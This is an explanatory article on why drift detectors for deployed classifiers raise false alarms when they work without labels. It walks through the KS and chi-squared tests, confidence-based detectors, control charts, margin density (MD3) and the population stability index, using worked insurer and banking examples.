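# Why drift detectors without labels raise false alarms, and how to tell noise from real change

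## What does a label-free drift detector watch, and what is a false alarm?

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into classes from examples that come with the correct class, called a label. Engineers train it on past data and then use it on new data, where its accuracy depends on how closely the new data resemble the old. A change in the distribution of the data after training is called drift, concept drift, or dataset shift. Its effect on the classifier's accuracy ranges from none to severe. A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold.

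Counting a classifier's mistakes is the direct way to find out whether it has become worse, but that takes labels. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort claims into honest and fraudulent. The classifier handles a claim in a fraction of a second, but the insurer learns the truth only months later, when an investigation closes. If the insurer rejects a claim because of the classifier's prediction, it may never learn the truth. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists this among the recurring difficulties: labels arrive late, never arrive, or are lost because someone acted on the prediction.

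*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that handled 300 cases a day while its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, declined. When labels arrived immediately, a detector that used them raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm was also about a week late. With the delays of months to years that are usual for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm within the simulated period.

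### Scores and windows

Label-free detectors use data that is available on the day. Some compare the classifier's inputs, which for the insurer are the details of the claims. Others compare its outputs. For each claim, the output is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of fraud. (A classifier with more than two classes gives a probability for each class.) The insurer sends a claim with a score of 0.97 to its investigators and pays one with a score of 0.02. At scores around 0.5, the classifier is close to guessing. Scores are convenient to monitor because a claim may have a hundred fields but has only one score. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) points out this advantage.

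A single score can't show drift, so the insurer has to compare batches. It keeps a reference window, say 2,000 scores from a week soon after launch when investigators had checked that the classifier worked well. It compares these with a detection window, the 2,000 most recent scores. Suppose 8% of the reference scores and 9% of the recent scores are above 0.5. The detector has to determine whether the claims have changed or the difference is due to chance.

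Some benchmark papers use "detection window" in another sense. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), it means the stretch of time around a known change within which an alarm counts as correct. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way.

### What can change in the data

Write X for the details of a claim and Y for the truth about it, honest or fraudulent. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting a claim with those details and that truth, and it splits into two factors:

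P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of incoming claims, and P(Y|X) is the probability of fraud for a claim with given details. Either can change without the other.

Virtual drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hailstorm brings an insurer many claims for dented cars. The mix of claims changes, but a hail claim with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before the storm.

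Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose an insurer used to count a claim as fraudulent if the customer had inflated it by at least 50%, and now does so at 20%. The same claims come in, but some that used to count as honest now count as fraudulent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses a similar change of threshold to show that P(Y|X) can change without any change in P(X). Outside events can also cause real drift. In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), doctors after 2020 might label certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, where earlier they would have labeled them as bacterial pneumonia.

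Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each class, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones arrive within a month of the start of the policy. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, the probability that an early claim is fraudulent is 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 17%. If the share of fraud doubles to 10% and fraudsters behave as before, that probability rises to 31%, while the share of early claims among all claims rises only from 11.5% to 13%. So label shift generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). Lipton and colleagues give a medical example in which a classifier marks 0.1% of X-rays as pneumonia in the autumn and 5% in January, because an outbreak has made pneumonia more common while the disease itself looks the same.

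A classifier can get worse under virtual drift and better under real drift. The hailstorm may bring claims of a kind that was rare in the training data, for which the classifier learned only a rough rule. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call this zoom-in virtual drift. The true rule has not changed, but the model now performs badly because the data have concentrated where it was weakest. Real drift may raise the probability of fraud in some suspicious type of claim from 90% to 95%, and a classifier that already flagged such claims will then be wrong about them less often. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call the connection between real drift and a model's loss "rather vague" and dependent on the type of model and the set-up.

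### The test behind the alarm

Many detectors use a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two batches of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did, and the test measures how unlikely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if that were true.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice. For every cut-off between 0 and 1, it compares the share of reference scores at or below the cut-off with the share of recent scores at or below it. The largest difference between the two shares is the KS distance. To see whether a distance is surprising, one could pool all 4,000 scores, shuffle them, split them into two groups of 2,000 and measure the distance again, many thousands of times. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so if just 1 shuffle in 1,000 gives a distance as large as the real one, chance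 is a poor explanation. In practice, a formula replaces the shuffling.

The operator chooses the test's significance level in advance. A level of 0.05 means that the test will raise an alarm in 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. With 2,000 scores in each of the two windows, that puts the threshold at a KS distance of about 0.043. Power is the probability of an alarm when the data has changed. It grows with the size of the change and the size of the windows, and the operator cannot set it directly. With 200 scores in each window, the threshold rises to about 0.136, and the test will miss most changes smaller than that.

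### Two kinds of false alarm

A low significance level limits one kind of false alarm, the chance alarm, which is raised although the distribution has not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured chance alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from the reference data, so every alarm was due to chance. With batches of 50, the population stability index, a popular measure that compares the shares of data falling into a set of bins, gave an alarm on all 30 days. The KS test gave fewer than one alarm on average.

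A harmless-change alarm is an alarm raised by a change that did occur but has not lowered the model's accuracy by more than the operator is willing to accept. That limit is the tolerated loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build it into the null hypothesis:

R_T ≤ R_S + ε

Here R_S is the model's expected error on the original data, R_T is its expected error on the new data, and ε is the tolerated loss. Any alarm raised while this inequality holds is false, even if the data have drifted. Podkopaev and Ramdas require a warning system to ignore benign shifts and to keep continuous monitoring from inflating its false-alarm rate. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

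Papers often write "false alarm" or "false positive" without saying which sense they mean. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as false if it falls outside the window around a true drift, so an alarm set off by the hailstorm is a correct detection in their benchmark. Podkopaev and Ramdas would count the same alarm as false if the classifier's error stayed within tolerance. Two later proposals, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), also define false alarms by harm. False-alarm rates based on drift therefore can't be compared with rates based on harm.

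Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three sales-forecasting models at IBM during March 2022. Every KS test on the models' inputs and predictions was highly significant, but the forecasts, checked a week later against actual sales, were as good as before. In one comparison, the KS distance between training-time and current predictions was 0.065, a small but visible shift in the curve. The threshold was 0.0033 for windows of 332,000. The period was short and no model got worse, so the study could not show whether the tests would have given useful warning of a real decline.

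Suppose the hailstorm opens a gap of the same size, 0.065, between the distributions of the insurer's scores before and after the storm, while the classifier's error stays at 10%. The insurer tolerates an error of up to 15%. The table compares the KS test with a monitor that uses a few labels. Each week, investigators settle 50 randomly chosen claims right away, and the monitor raises an alarm if the classifier got 8 or more of them wrong.

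| Monitor | Alarms per 100 weeks, nothing changed | Alarms per 100 weeks, harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| KS test at level 0.05, two windows of 2,000 scores | 5 | more than 90 |
| Mistakes among 50 labelled claims, alarm at 8 or more | 12 | 12 |

The KS test does well in the first column and very badly in the second, because its significance level limits only chance alarms and the storm really has changed the scores. Counting mistakes gives the opposite pattern. The storm doesn't affect the number of mistakes, so it adds no alarms, but 50 claims are a small sample, and the count reaches 8 by chance in about one week in eight. Larger windows make the KS test worse, since its chance alarms stay at 5% while it can detect ever smaller harmless changes.

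One partial remedy is to test whether the difference exceeds a chosen size. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool whose tests assess how likely it is that the recent data come from a distribution within a small distance of the reference. This prevents alarms over trivial differences, but a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less accurate.

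### The complaint, and what false alarms cost

An often-repeated complaint about label-free detection, from *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018), covers both kinds of false alarm. The paper introduces a method that asks for labels only after a label-free test has raised suspicion, and justifies this by pointing to the weakness of detectors that watch only a classifier's outputs. It calls these detectors "prone to false positives" because noise is difficult to tell apart from a change of distribution, which is a complaint about chance alarms. The next sentence concerns operators who mistake virtual drift for real drift, which is mostly a matter of harmless changes. The two kinds need different remedies. A stricter threshold or a bigger sample will deal with noise, but after a hailstorm the scores really have changed, so a bigger sample only makes the alarm more certain.

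Yu and colleagues also note that an operator who mistakes virtual drift for real drift collects new labels and then retrains a classifier that did not need it. For the insurer, those labels take hours of investigators' time. Retraining can also start without anyone judging whether the drift is real. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that monitoring, including drift tests, often triggers retraining automatically.

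Third, false alarms burden the people who answer them. Suppose the insurer tests weekly at a level of 0.05, one harmful change occurs in a year, and the test has an 80% chance of catching it. The insurer can expect about 2.6 chance alarms and 0.8 useful ones that year, so fewer than one alarm in four deserves a response, even without counting alarms set off by hailstorms. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers complained of alerts that go off while the model is performing adequately, many of them from simple data-quality checks on individual inputs and predictions. One said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and put the share needing no immediate action at 90%. Teams that had too many alerts silenced some of them, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. The more experienced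 engineers preferred to keep the alerts on and filter them by eye, since even a false alert can be informative to someone who knows how the system usually behaves. Engineers at one company had started building a model to decide which alerts to show them, based on their past reactions to each type.

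## How does a stream of model outputs become an alarm?

Researchers who monitored a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs mostly hoped to avoid false alarms. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates why with a drawing of two classifiers trained on different features of the same data. A single shift in the data leaves one classifier as accurate as before and breaks the other completely. A detector that monitors only the inputs measures the same change in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm for the first classifier or misses the failure of the second.

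Suppose one insurer's fraud classifier relies on the size of a claim and another's on the age of the policy. A sales campaign brings in many new customers, who file many honest claims on young policies. The classifier that relies on age starts to mark honest claims as fraud, while the one that relies on size works as before and its scores barely move.

Detectors that watch inputs usually weigh all features equally. HDDDM, the Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method, sorts the values of each feature into bins and computes

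H = √ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²

where p_i and q_i are the shares of reference and recent values in bin i. It then averages H over the features. If a claim has a hundred fields and the classifier uses ten of them, a change in any of the other ninety raises the average without altering a single score. A detector that watches scores ignores such a change.

A detector that monitors only a model's outputs can miss changes in the inputs, because many different inputs produce the same output. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note that one can easily construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the outputs. They guess that such shifts are very rare unless someone is trying to cause them.

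### The KS test on scores

The KS test raises an alarm when the KS distance D between the two windows of scores is too large for chance:

D > c(α) · √((n + m) / (n · m))

Here n and m are the sizes of the two windows, and c(α) is about 1.36 at a significance level of 0.05 and 1.63 at 0.01. For two windows of 2,000 scores, lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 0.043 to 0.051. The test's sensitivity depends on both the significance level and the window sizes.

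A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities for every input, but the KS test can handle only one of them at a time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run one test per class and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten classes, each test runs at 0.005, and the threshold for windows of 2,000 rises to 0.055. The correction keeps the overall probability of a chance alarm at or below 5% even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the ten probabilities always add up to 1. In their experiments on two sets of small images with many kinds of artificial shift, testing the outputs of an already trained classifier detected shifts better than the other ways they tried of condensing the images.

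### The chi-squared test on predicted classes

A simpler detector ignores the scores and counts how often the classifier predicts each class. The chi-squared test arranges the counts in a table with one row per window and one column per class, and computes

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

over all cells. O is the observed count, and E is the count that the cell would hold if both windows had the same class shares. The alarm goes off when X² exceeds a critical value, which depends on the significance level and the number of classes. With two classes and a level of 0.05, it is 3.84.

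In the insurer's two windows of 2,000 scores from the previous section, 160 scores (8%) and 180 scores (9%) were above 0.5. The expected count is 170 in each window, which gives an X² of about 1.3, too low for an alarm. The recent count would have to reach 196, or 9.8%, to set one off.

Lipton and colleagues showed what such a test can establish under label shift, a change in the class shares alone. They call the method black-box shift detection, because it needs nothing from the classifier except its predictions. Suppose the insurer's classifier flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 5% of all claims are fraudulent, it flags

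0.70 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 8.25%

of claims. If fraud doubles to 10%, it flags 11.5%, and with windows of 2,000 claims X² jumps to about 12. The calculation also runs backwards: from 11.5% flagged, the insurer can recover the fraud rate as (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 10%.

Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, under label shift, the predicted shares change if and only if the true shares do, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often cases of each true class receive each predicted class. With two classes, it is invertible unless the classifier flags the same percentage of fraudulent and honest claims, in which case its predictions carry no information about fraud. In their tests on handwritten digits, the rate of chance alarms stayed at the intended level, and a more accurate classifier made the detector more likely to catch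 a real shift.

The chi-squared test cannot detect a score falling from 0.97 to 0.6 when the predicted class stays the same, but it does catch changes that confidence-based detectors miss. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on two language models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 shifted ones. In some streams, the shift changed only the mix of classes among news articles, making some classes much rarer than others. The chi-squared test, which compared the 50 latest predictions with the reference frequencies, detected 95% of these shifts for the smaller model and 99% for the larger. The confidence-based detectors found none, because each article was still of a familiar kind and the models' confidence stayed the same.

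Few of the detections for the smaller model indicated any harm. The model classified about 90% of the shifted articles correctly, compared with 78.5% of its reference data, which included harder tasks. An operator who cares about accuracy would classify these detections as harmless-change alarms.

### Divergence between batches of confidence values

Confidence Distribution Batch Detection (CDBD) first appeared in 2011. *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence* (Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany, 2013) gives a fuller account, using streams of documents and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary and bases its confidence on an input's distance from that boundary.

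CDBD takes the first 100 documents after training as its reference window. It sorts their confidence values into bins half a unit wide between −2 and 2, does the same with every later batch of 100, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms:

KL = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the shares of the two batches in bin i. The divergence is 0 when the histograms match and grows as they separate.

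The formula does not set a threshold for drift, so CDBD estimates one from the stream. It measures how far each of the next five batches diverges from the reference and sets the threshold one standard deviation above the mean of those divergences. It raises an alarm only when at least x of the last y batches exceed the threshold, a rule from factory quality control. If the divergences were independent and followed a bell curve, a single stable batch would exceed the threshold about 16% of the time. At least two out of three would do so about 7% of the time, and at least three out of five about 3%. The operator can adjust the sensitivity by changing the number of standard deviations or x and y, but a stricter rule takes longer to react.

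Lindstrom and colleagues tried thresholds of two and three standard deviations, but these could not separate the batches before a change from those after it. Even one standard deviation was too high for a stream of newsgroup messages with unequal classes. The two-out-of-three rule missed the change there, and accuracy ended at 71.7%, below the 73.5% of a classifier that was never updated. The rule detected the change when the threshold was lowered to the mean. On two other streams with unequal classes, the rule raised alarms where the experimenters had made no change. They suspect, but could not verify, that the news in one collection had drifted on its own.

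Over eight streams, the two-out-of-three rule used labels for 3% to 42% of the documents and was about as accurate as a detector that needed every label. Much of the labelling was for retraining. After each alarm, CDBD collects documents until it has enough of both classes, which can take many documents because relevant documents or spam can be rare.

### Control charts

Control charts, from which CDBD took its x-out-of-y rule, follow a production process over time and signal when it leaves its normal range. Drift researchers first used them on a classifier's errors, which requires labels, but they work on any quantity the classifier outputs. A chart updates with every new value, so it can add up many deviations that are too small to stand out alone.

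The cumulative sum chart, CUSUM, starts at M_0 = 0 and updates by

M_t = max(0, M_{t−1} + x_t − ν)

where x_t is the latest value and ν is the deviation that the operator is willing to ignore. It raises an alarm when M_t exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose the insurer rescales its scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference window, and chooses ν = 0.5 and θ = 5. While nothing changes, each claim lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. If the mean score rises by one standard deviation, each claim adds 0.5 on average, and the alarm comes after roughly ten claims. Raising either setting makes the chart less sensitive.

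Another common chart keeps an exponentially weighted moving average:

M_t = λ · M_{t−1} + (1 − λ) · x_t

The chart raises an alarm when M_t lies more than θ standard deviations from its reference mean. A λ close to 1 gives the chart a long memory, which smooths out noise but slows its response.

The quantity being charted can matter more than the type of chart. Saeed and colleagues ran CUSUM on the highest probability a model gave to any option, and on the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. When the stream moved to a new subject area, the chart of the highest probability caught 98% of the shifts for the smaller model and 97% for the larger, while the entropy chart caught 33% and 6%. The researchers set every threshold by simulation so that at most 5% of unshifted streams would raise an alarm. Their detectors raised alarms on 2% to 10% of new unshifted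 streams, depending on the detector.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, also describe their detector as statistical process control, but it is closer to the two-sample tests, and they apply it to input features. It splits the training data, the reference window and the detection window into n batches each. For each training batch, it measures the distance to a reference batch and to a recent batch, and takes the difference:

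d_i = dist(T_i, R_i) − dist(T_i, D_i)

If nothing has changed, these differences average zero. A paired t-test checks whether their mean is further from zero than chance would explain, and the test's significance level sets how sensitive the alarm is. At a level of 0.05, three versions with different distance measures raised false alarms in 3% to 6% of simulated runs.

An operator could also feed the procedure a classifier's probabilities instead of input features. Tan and colleagues simulated a change that made 100 features weakly correlated with one another without changing any feature's own distribution. Separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction missed the change in 91% to 99% of runs because each test covers only one feature. The batch method with Kullback–Leibler divergence missed it in at most 5%. Separate tests on the probabilities of ten classes can miss the same kind of change,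 since each covers only one class.

### Margin density and the MD3 algorithm

CDBD and the KS test react to a change anywhere in the scores. If a hailstorm moved many of the insurer's honest claims from 0.02 to 0.10, both would detect a large shift, even though the classifier would still label all of those claims honest. Sethi and Kantardzic proposed watching only the uncertain region around the decision boundary, where mistakes are most likely. Their detector, MD3 (Margin Density Drift Detection), tracks the share of samples in that region, called the margin density.

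An SVM defines the region during training. It computes w · x + b for an input x, predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative, and treats results between −1 and 1 as its margin. The margin density is then

MD = (number of inputs with |w · x + b| ≤ 1) / (number of inputs)

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, output a class but no margin. For these, Sethi and Kantardzic train an ensemble of 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and average the trees' outputs into probabilities for the two classes. An input counts as uncertain if the two probabilities differ by 0.5 or less. Trees that rely on different features tend to disagree when some of those features change, so more inputs count as uncertain.

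MD3 learns the normal margin density and its standard deviation by repeatedly setting aside part of the training data and measuring the density there. In use, it updates a moving average with every input and suspects drift when

|MD_t − MD_ref| > θ · σ_ref

The operator chooses θ between 0 and 3. Suppose 6% of the insurer's claims are normally uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and θ is 2. The alarm goes off when the moving average falls below 4% or rises above 8%. If the true share jumps to 12% and the average has a memory of 500 claims, the alarm goes off after about 200 claims. MD3 raises an alarm for falls as well as rises because some harmful changes leave few or no cases in the uncertain region.

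After an alarm, MD3 collects labels for the next batch. If accuracy on that batch is more than θ standard deviations below its reference value, MD3 confirms the drift and retrains the classifier on those labels. Otherwise it discards the labels, and Sethi and Kantardzic count the alarm as false. Because their count depends on whether accuracy fell enough, it does not distinguish alarms caused by chance from alarms caused by real but harmless changes.

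Sethi and Kantardzic first moved 500 artificial data points in various directions relative to an SVM's boundary. Two shifts of equal size gave the same Hellinger distance, 0.58. The shift away from the boundary left the error unchanged and changed the margin density by only 0.04. The shift towards it raised the error by 5 percentage points and changed the margin density by 0.42. A third, more extreme shift raised the error by 50 percentage points but changed the margin density by only 0.05, because the data points had landed far from the boundary, so MD3 would have missed it. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare in practice and leave them to other detectors.

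Another artificial test changed an increasing number of 20 features, five of which were irrelevant to the classifier. The classifier's error rose once 12 features had changed. Margin density reacted after 11 changes, average uncertainty over all inputs after 6, and the Hellinger distance after the first, which was to an irrelevant feature.

### MD3's results in 2017

In their main experiments, Sethi and Kantardzic compared MD3, in its SVM and ensemble versions, with HDDDM and with a detector that tracked accuracy using every label. They used six public datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, and set θ to 2 for every detector.

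For the artificial drift, they ranked each dataset's features by how informative they are about the class. Halfway through the stream, they swapped values among the top quarter of features for one class. This cut the classifier's accuracy sharply, in one case from 85% to 59%. In a second run, they did the same with the bottom quarter, which barely affected accuracy. The cybersecurity data covered two collections of email spam, phishing websites and network intrusions, and contained natural drift.

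| Result | Accuracy tracking with all labels | MD3 | HDDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, important features changed (6 datasets) | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms, unimportant features changed (6 datasets) | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| False alarms, cybersecurity (4 datasets) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Average share of samples labelled, cybersecurity | 100% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy, cybersecurity | 91.6% | 90.3% (SVM), 90.7% (ensemble) | 88.3% |

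The two versions of MD3 raised the same number of alarms throughout. All the detectors found the harmful artificial drift in all six datasets, where MD3's final accuracy was about one percentage point below accuracy tracking's. On the cybersecurity data, a classifier without updates averaged 72.8% accuracy. On the phishing data, accuracy tracking signalled two drifts and MD3 signalled one. Results were similar on two further benchmark streams, which covered electricity prices and forest cover. MD3 used 13% of the labels on the electricity data, compared with 26% for HDDDM, and between 24% and 30% on the forest data, compared with 34% for HDDDM.

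The gap in false alarms is large, but the counts are small and come from ten datasets. HDDDM was the only other label-free detector tested, so the results show that margin density beat one feature-based detector, but not how it compares with a KS test or a chi-squared test on the same classifier's outputs. The artificial drift also favored MD3, because Sethi and Kantardzic chose which features to change by their importance for classification, which HDDDM does not take into account. The zeros for accuracy tracking are not very informative, because the study counts an alarm as false when accuracy has not dropped, and that detector raises an alarm only when accuracy drops.

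MD3 also depends on the classifier spreading its weight over many features. When Sethi and Kantardzic used a form of logistic regression that keeps as few features as possible, MD3 found no drift in the phishing data, and accuracy was the same as for a classifier that was never updated. MD3 also missed the drift when the uncertain region was one tenth of its standard width, because too few samples fell inside it. MD3 did less well in later comparisons, on other data and against methods that also use a few labels.

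## How far do the statistics move by chance when nothing has changed?

A detector computes its statistic from a limited batch of inputs, so the value moves from batch to batch even when the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Statisticians call this movement sampling noise. For margin density, and for any other share, a short formula gives its size. If a true share p of inputs is uncertain and a batch holds n inputs, the share measured in the batch has a standard error, its typical distance from the true value, of

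SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 26.5% of its inputs (its margin density). The standard error of the measured share is 4.4 percentage points with 100 inputs and 2.0 points with 500. About 95% of batches fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an unchanged stream gives margin densities between roughly 18% and 35% in batches of 100. With 100 inputs a day, a rise from 26% on Monday to 33% on Tuesday is not unusual. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs, and reducing it to one point takes about 1,950. An exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.998 is as noisy as a plain average of 999 inputs, so its standard error here is 1.4 points.

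The reference value is an estimate too. If it comes from 500 inputs and the recent value from 100, the standard error of the difference is √(4.4² + 2.0²) = 4.8 points, and a test at the 5% level flags only differences above about 9.5 points. The KS test on windows of 100 and 500 scores has a threshold of 1.36 × √(600 / 50,000) = 0.149, so it will often miss a change that moves one score in seven across a cut-off. Enlarging the reference window from 500 scores to 50,000 lowers the threshold only to 0.136, because most of the noise comes from the smaller window.

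### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones whose data they used to build a credit model. It sorts the scores into B bins and computes

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the recent and reference shares in bin i. This is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the usual cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. On Lewis's scale, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Industry often uses a single threshold of 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that practitioners apply such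 cut-offs without reference to error rates.

The cut-offs ignore sample size, but the PSI of an unchanged stream depends heavily on it. A bin adds a positive amount whether its share rises or falls, so chance differences accumulate instead of cancelling. When the differences are small, ln(p_i / q_i) is close to (p_i − q_i) / q_i, and therefore

PSI ≈ Σ (p_i − q_i)² / q_i

With n recent scores, m reference scores and no change, the average of (p_i − q_i)² is q_i · (1 − q_i) · (1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q_i leaves (1 − q_i) · (1/n + 1/m), and the B values of 1 − q_i add up to B − 1. This gives

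average PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and a very large reference window, the average PSI when nothing has changed is 0.18 for batches of 50, 0.09 for batches of 100 and 0.045 for batches of 200. A bank that checks 50 customers at a time will on average get a PSI close to 0.2 even when its customers have not changed.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, with ten equally full bins and a fixed reference. They counted how often the PSI reached 0.25, first with no change and then with a moderate shift that gave the whole population a PSI of 0.1.

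| Customers in the sample | Average PSI by the formula, no change | PSI of 0.25 or more, no change | PSI of 0.25 or more, moderate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.018 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

The third column shows that chance alarms disappear as the sample grows. The last column shows that the index almost never flags the moderate shift in a sample of 500. This result is consistent with Lewis's scale, because the true PSI of the shift is 0.1, which is below the threshold, and a larger sample brings the measured PSI closer to that value. Potgieter and colleagues treat the result as a second fault, which is therefore open to dispute. Whether the bank should worry about a shift of that size depends on the credit model, which the simulation did not include.

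The PSI threshold can be adjusted to the sample size. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo showed that a suitably rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, as du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*. With ten bins, the 5% threshold is 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. This gives 0.34 for a batch of 50 and a very large reference window, and 0.017 for the insurer's two windows of 2,000 scores. The customary 0.2 is too low for the first case and more than ten times too high for the second, if the aim is to catch every change that chance cannot explain.

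### Singh's comparison of five detectors

Singh ran the 30-day test of chance alarms on Adult Income, a public census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 people. Five detectors compared each daily batch with a fixed reference set. Singh repeated the test with five random seeds and averaged the results.

The detectors included PSI, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and the KS test. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks whether records resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble records in the other batch. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the gap between the two distributions directly. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell recent records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier does noticeably better than guessing. In a separate run, Singh gradually increased the ages in the data over ten days and measured the share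 of days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Alarm days out of 30, no change, batches of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | Drift days caught, ages raised by 10 years | Raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 66% | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 48% | 74% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 68% | 90% |
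| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI's alarms fell to 0.4 days at batches of 250 and to none from 300 upwards. The formula accounts for the result at 50, where a single feature with ten equally full bins exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time, so an alarm on at least one of 14 features is nearly certain. At batches of 100, however, the formula predicts alarms on about 7 days, and Singh counted 29. This is probably because several census features are categories with rare values, which cannot fill ten equal bins. A batch of 100 may contain nobody from a rare category, and du Pisanie and colleagues point out that an empty bin makes the PSI infinite. Monitoring software typically replaces the zero with a tiny share, which still leaves a large logarithm. The averages in the formula are therefore too low for data like these.

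The study drew its daily batches from the reference data, so they lack the ordinary day-to-day differences of a real stream. Its counts for the KS test are also suspiciously low. One correct test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 days, and 14 uncorrected tests on many more, but the KS test never averaged more than 0.4.

Singh also ran the KS test, MMD and LSDD with a Bonferroni correction and reports that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without the correction for all three detectors at every batch size. Singh gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD could not have used either level properly, because they estimated their p-values from 100 random shuffles, which gives p-values in steps of 0.01. If the software had corrected the KS test in every run, including the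 ones labelled as uncorrected, that would explain the KS test's low counts and identical rows. It would not explain the low counts for MMD, because MMD makes only one test a day.

The finding about PSI is sound, since it agrees with the formula and the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues. The figures for the other detectors are a poor guide to how often they would raise alarms by chance elsewhere, and the study has no usable evidence on the benefits or drawbacks of the correction.

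### Very large samples

Larger windows reduce noise, but they also let the KS test detect smaller harmless changes. A payment company that compares two windows of a million scores each has a KS threshold of 1.36 × √(2 / 1,000,000), or about 0.002. If 8% of the scores were above 0.5 last month and 8.3% are this month, the KS statistic is at least 0.003, so the test raises an alarm that few operators would want.

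In a banking example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model's development sample is half men and half women, and a later sample of 100,000 customers is 50.5% men. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects stability at any usual level. Some banks re-score millions of customers every month, and du Pisanie and colleagues think this is why classical tests are rarely used to monitor credit models.

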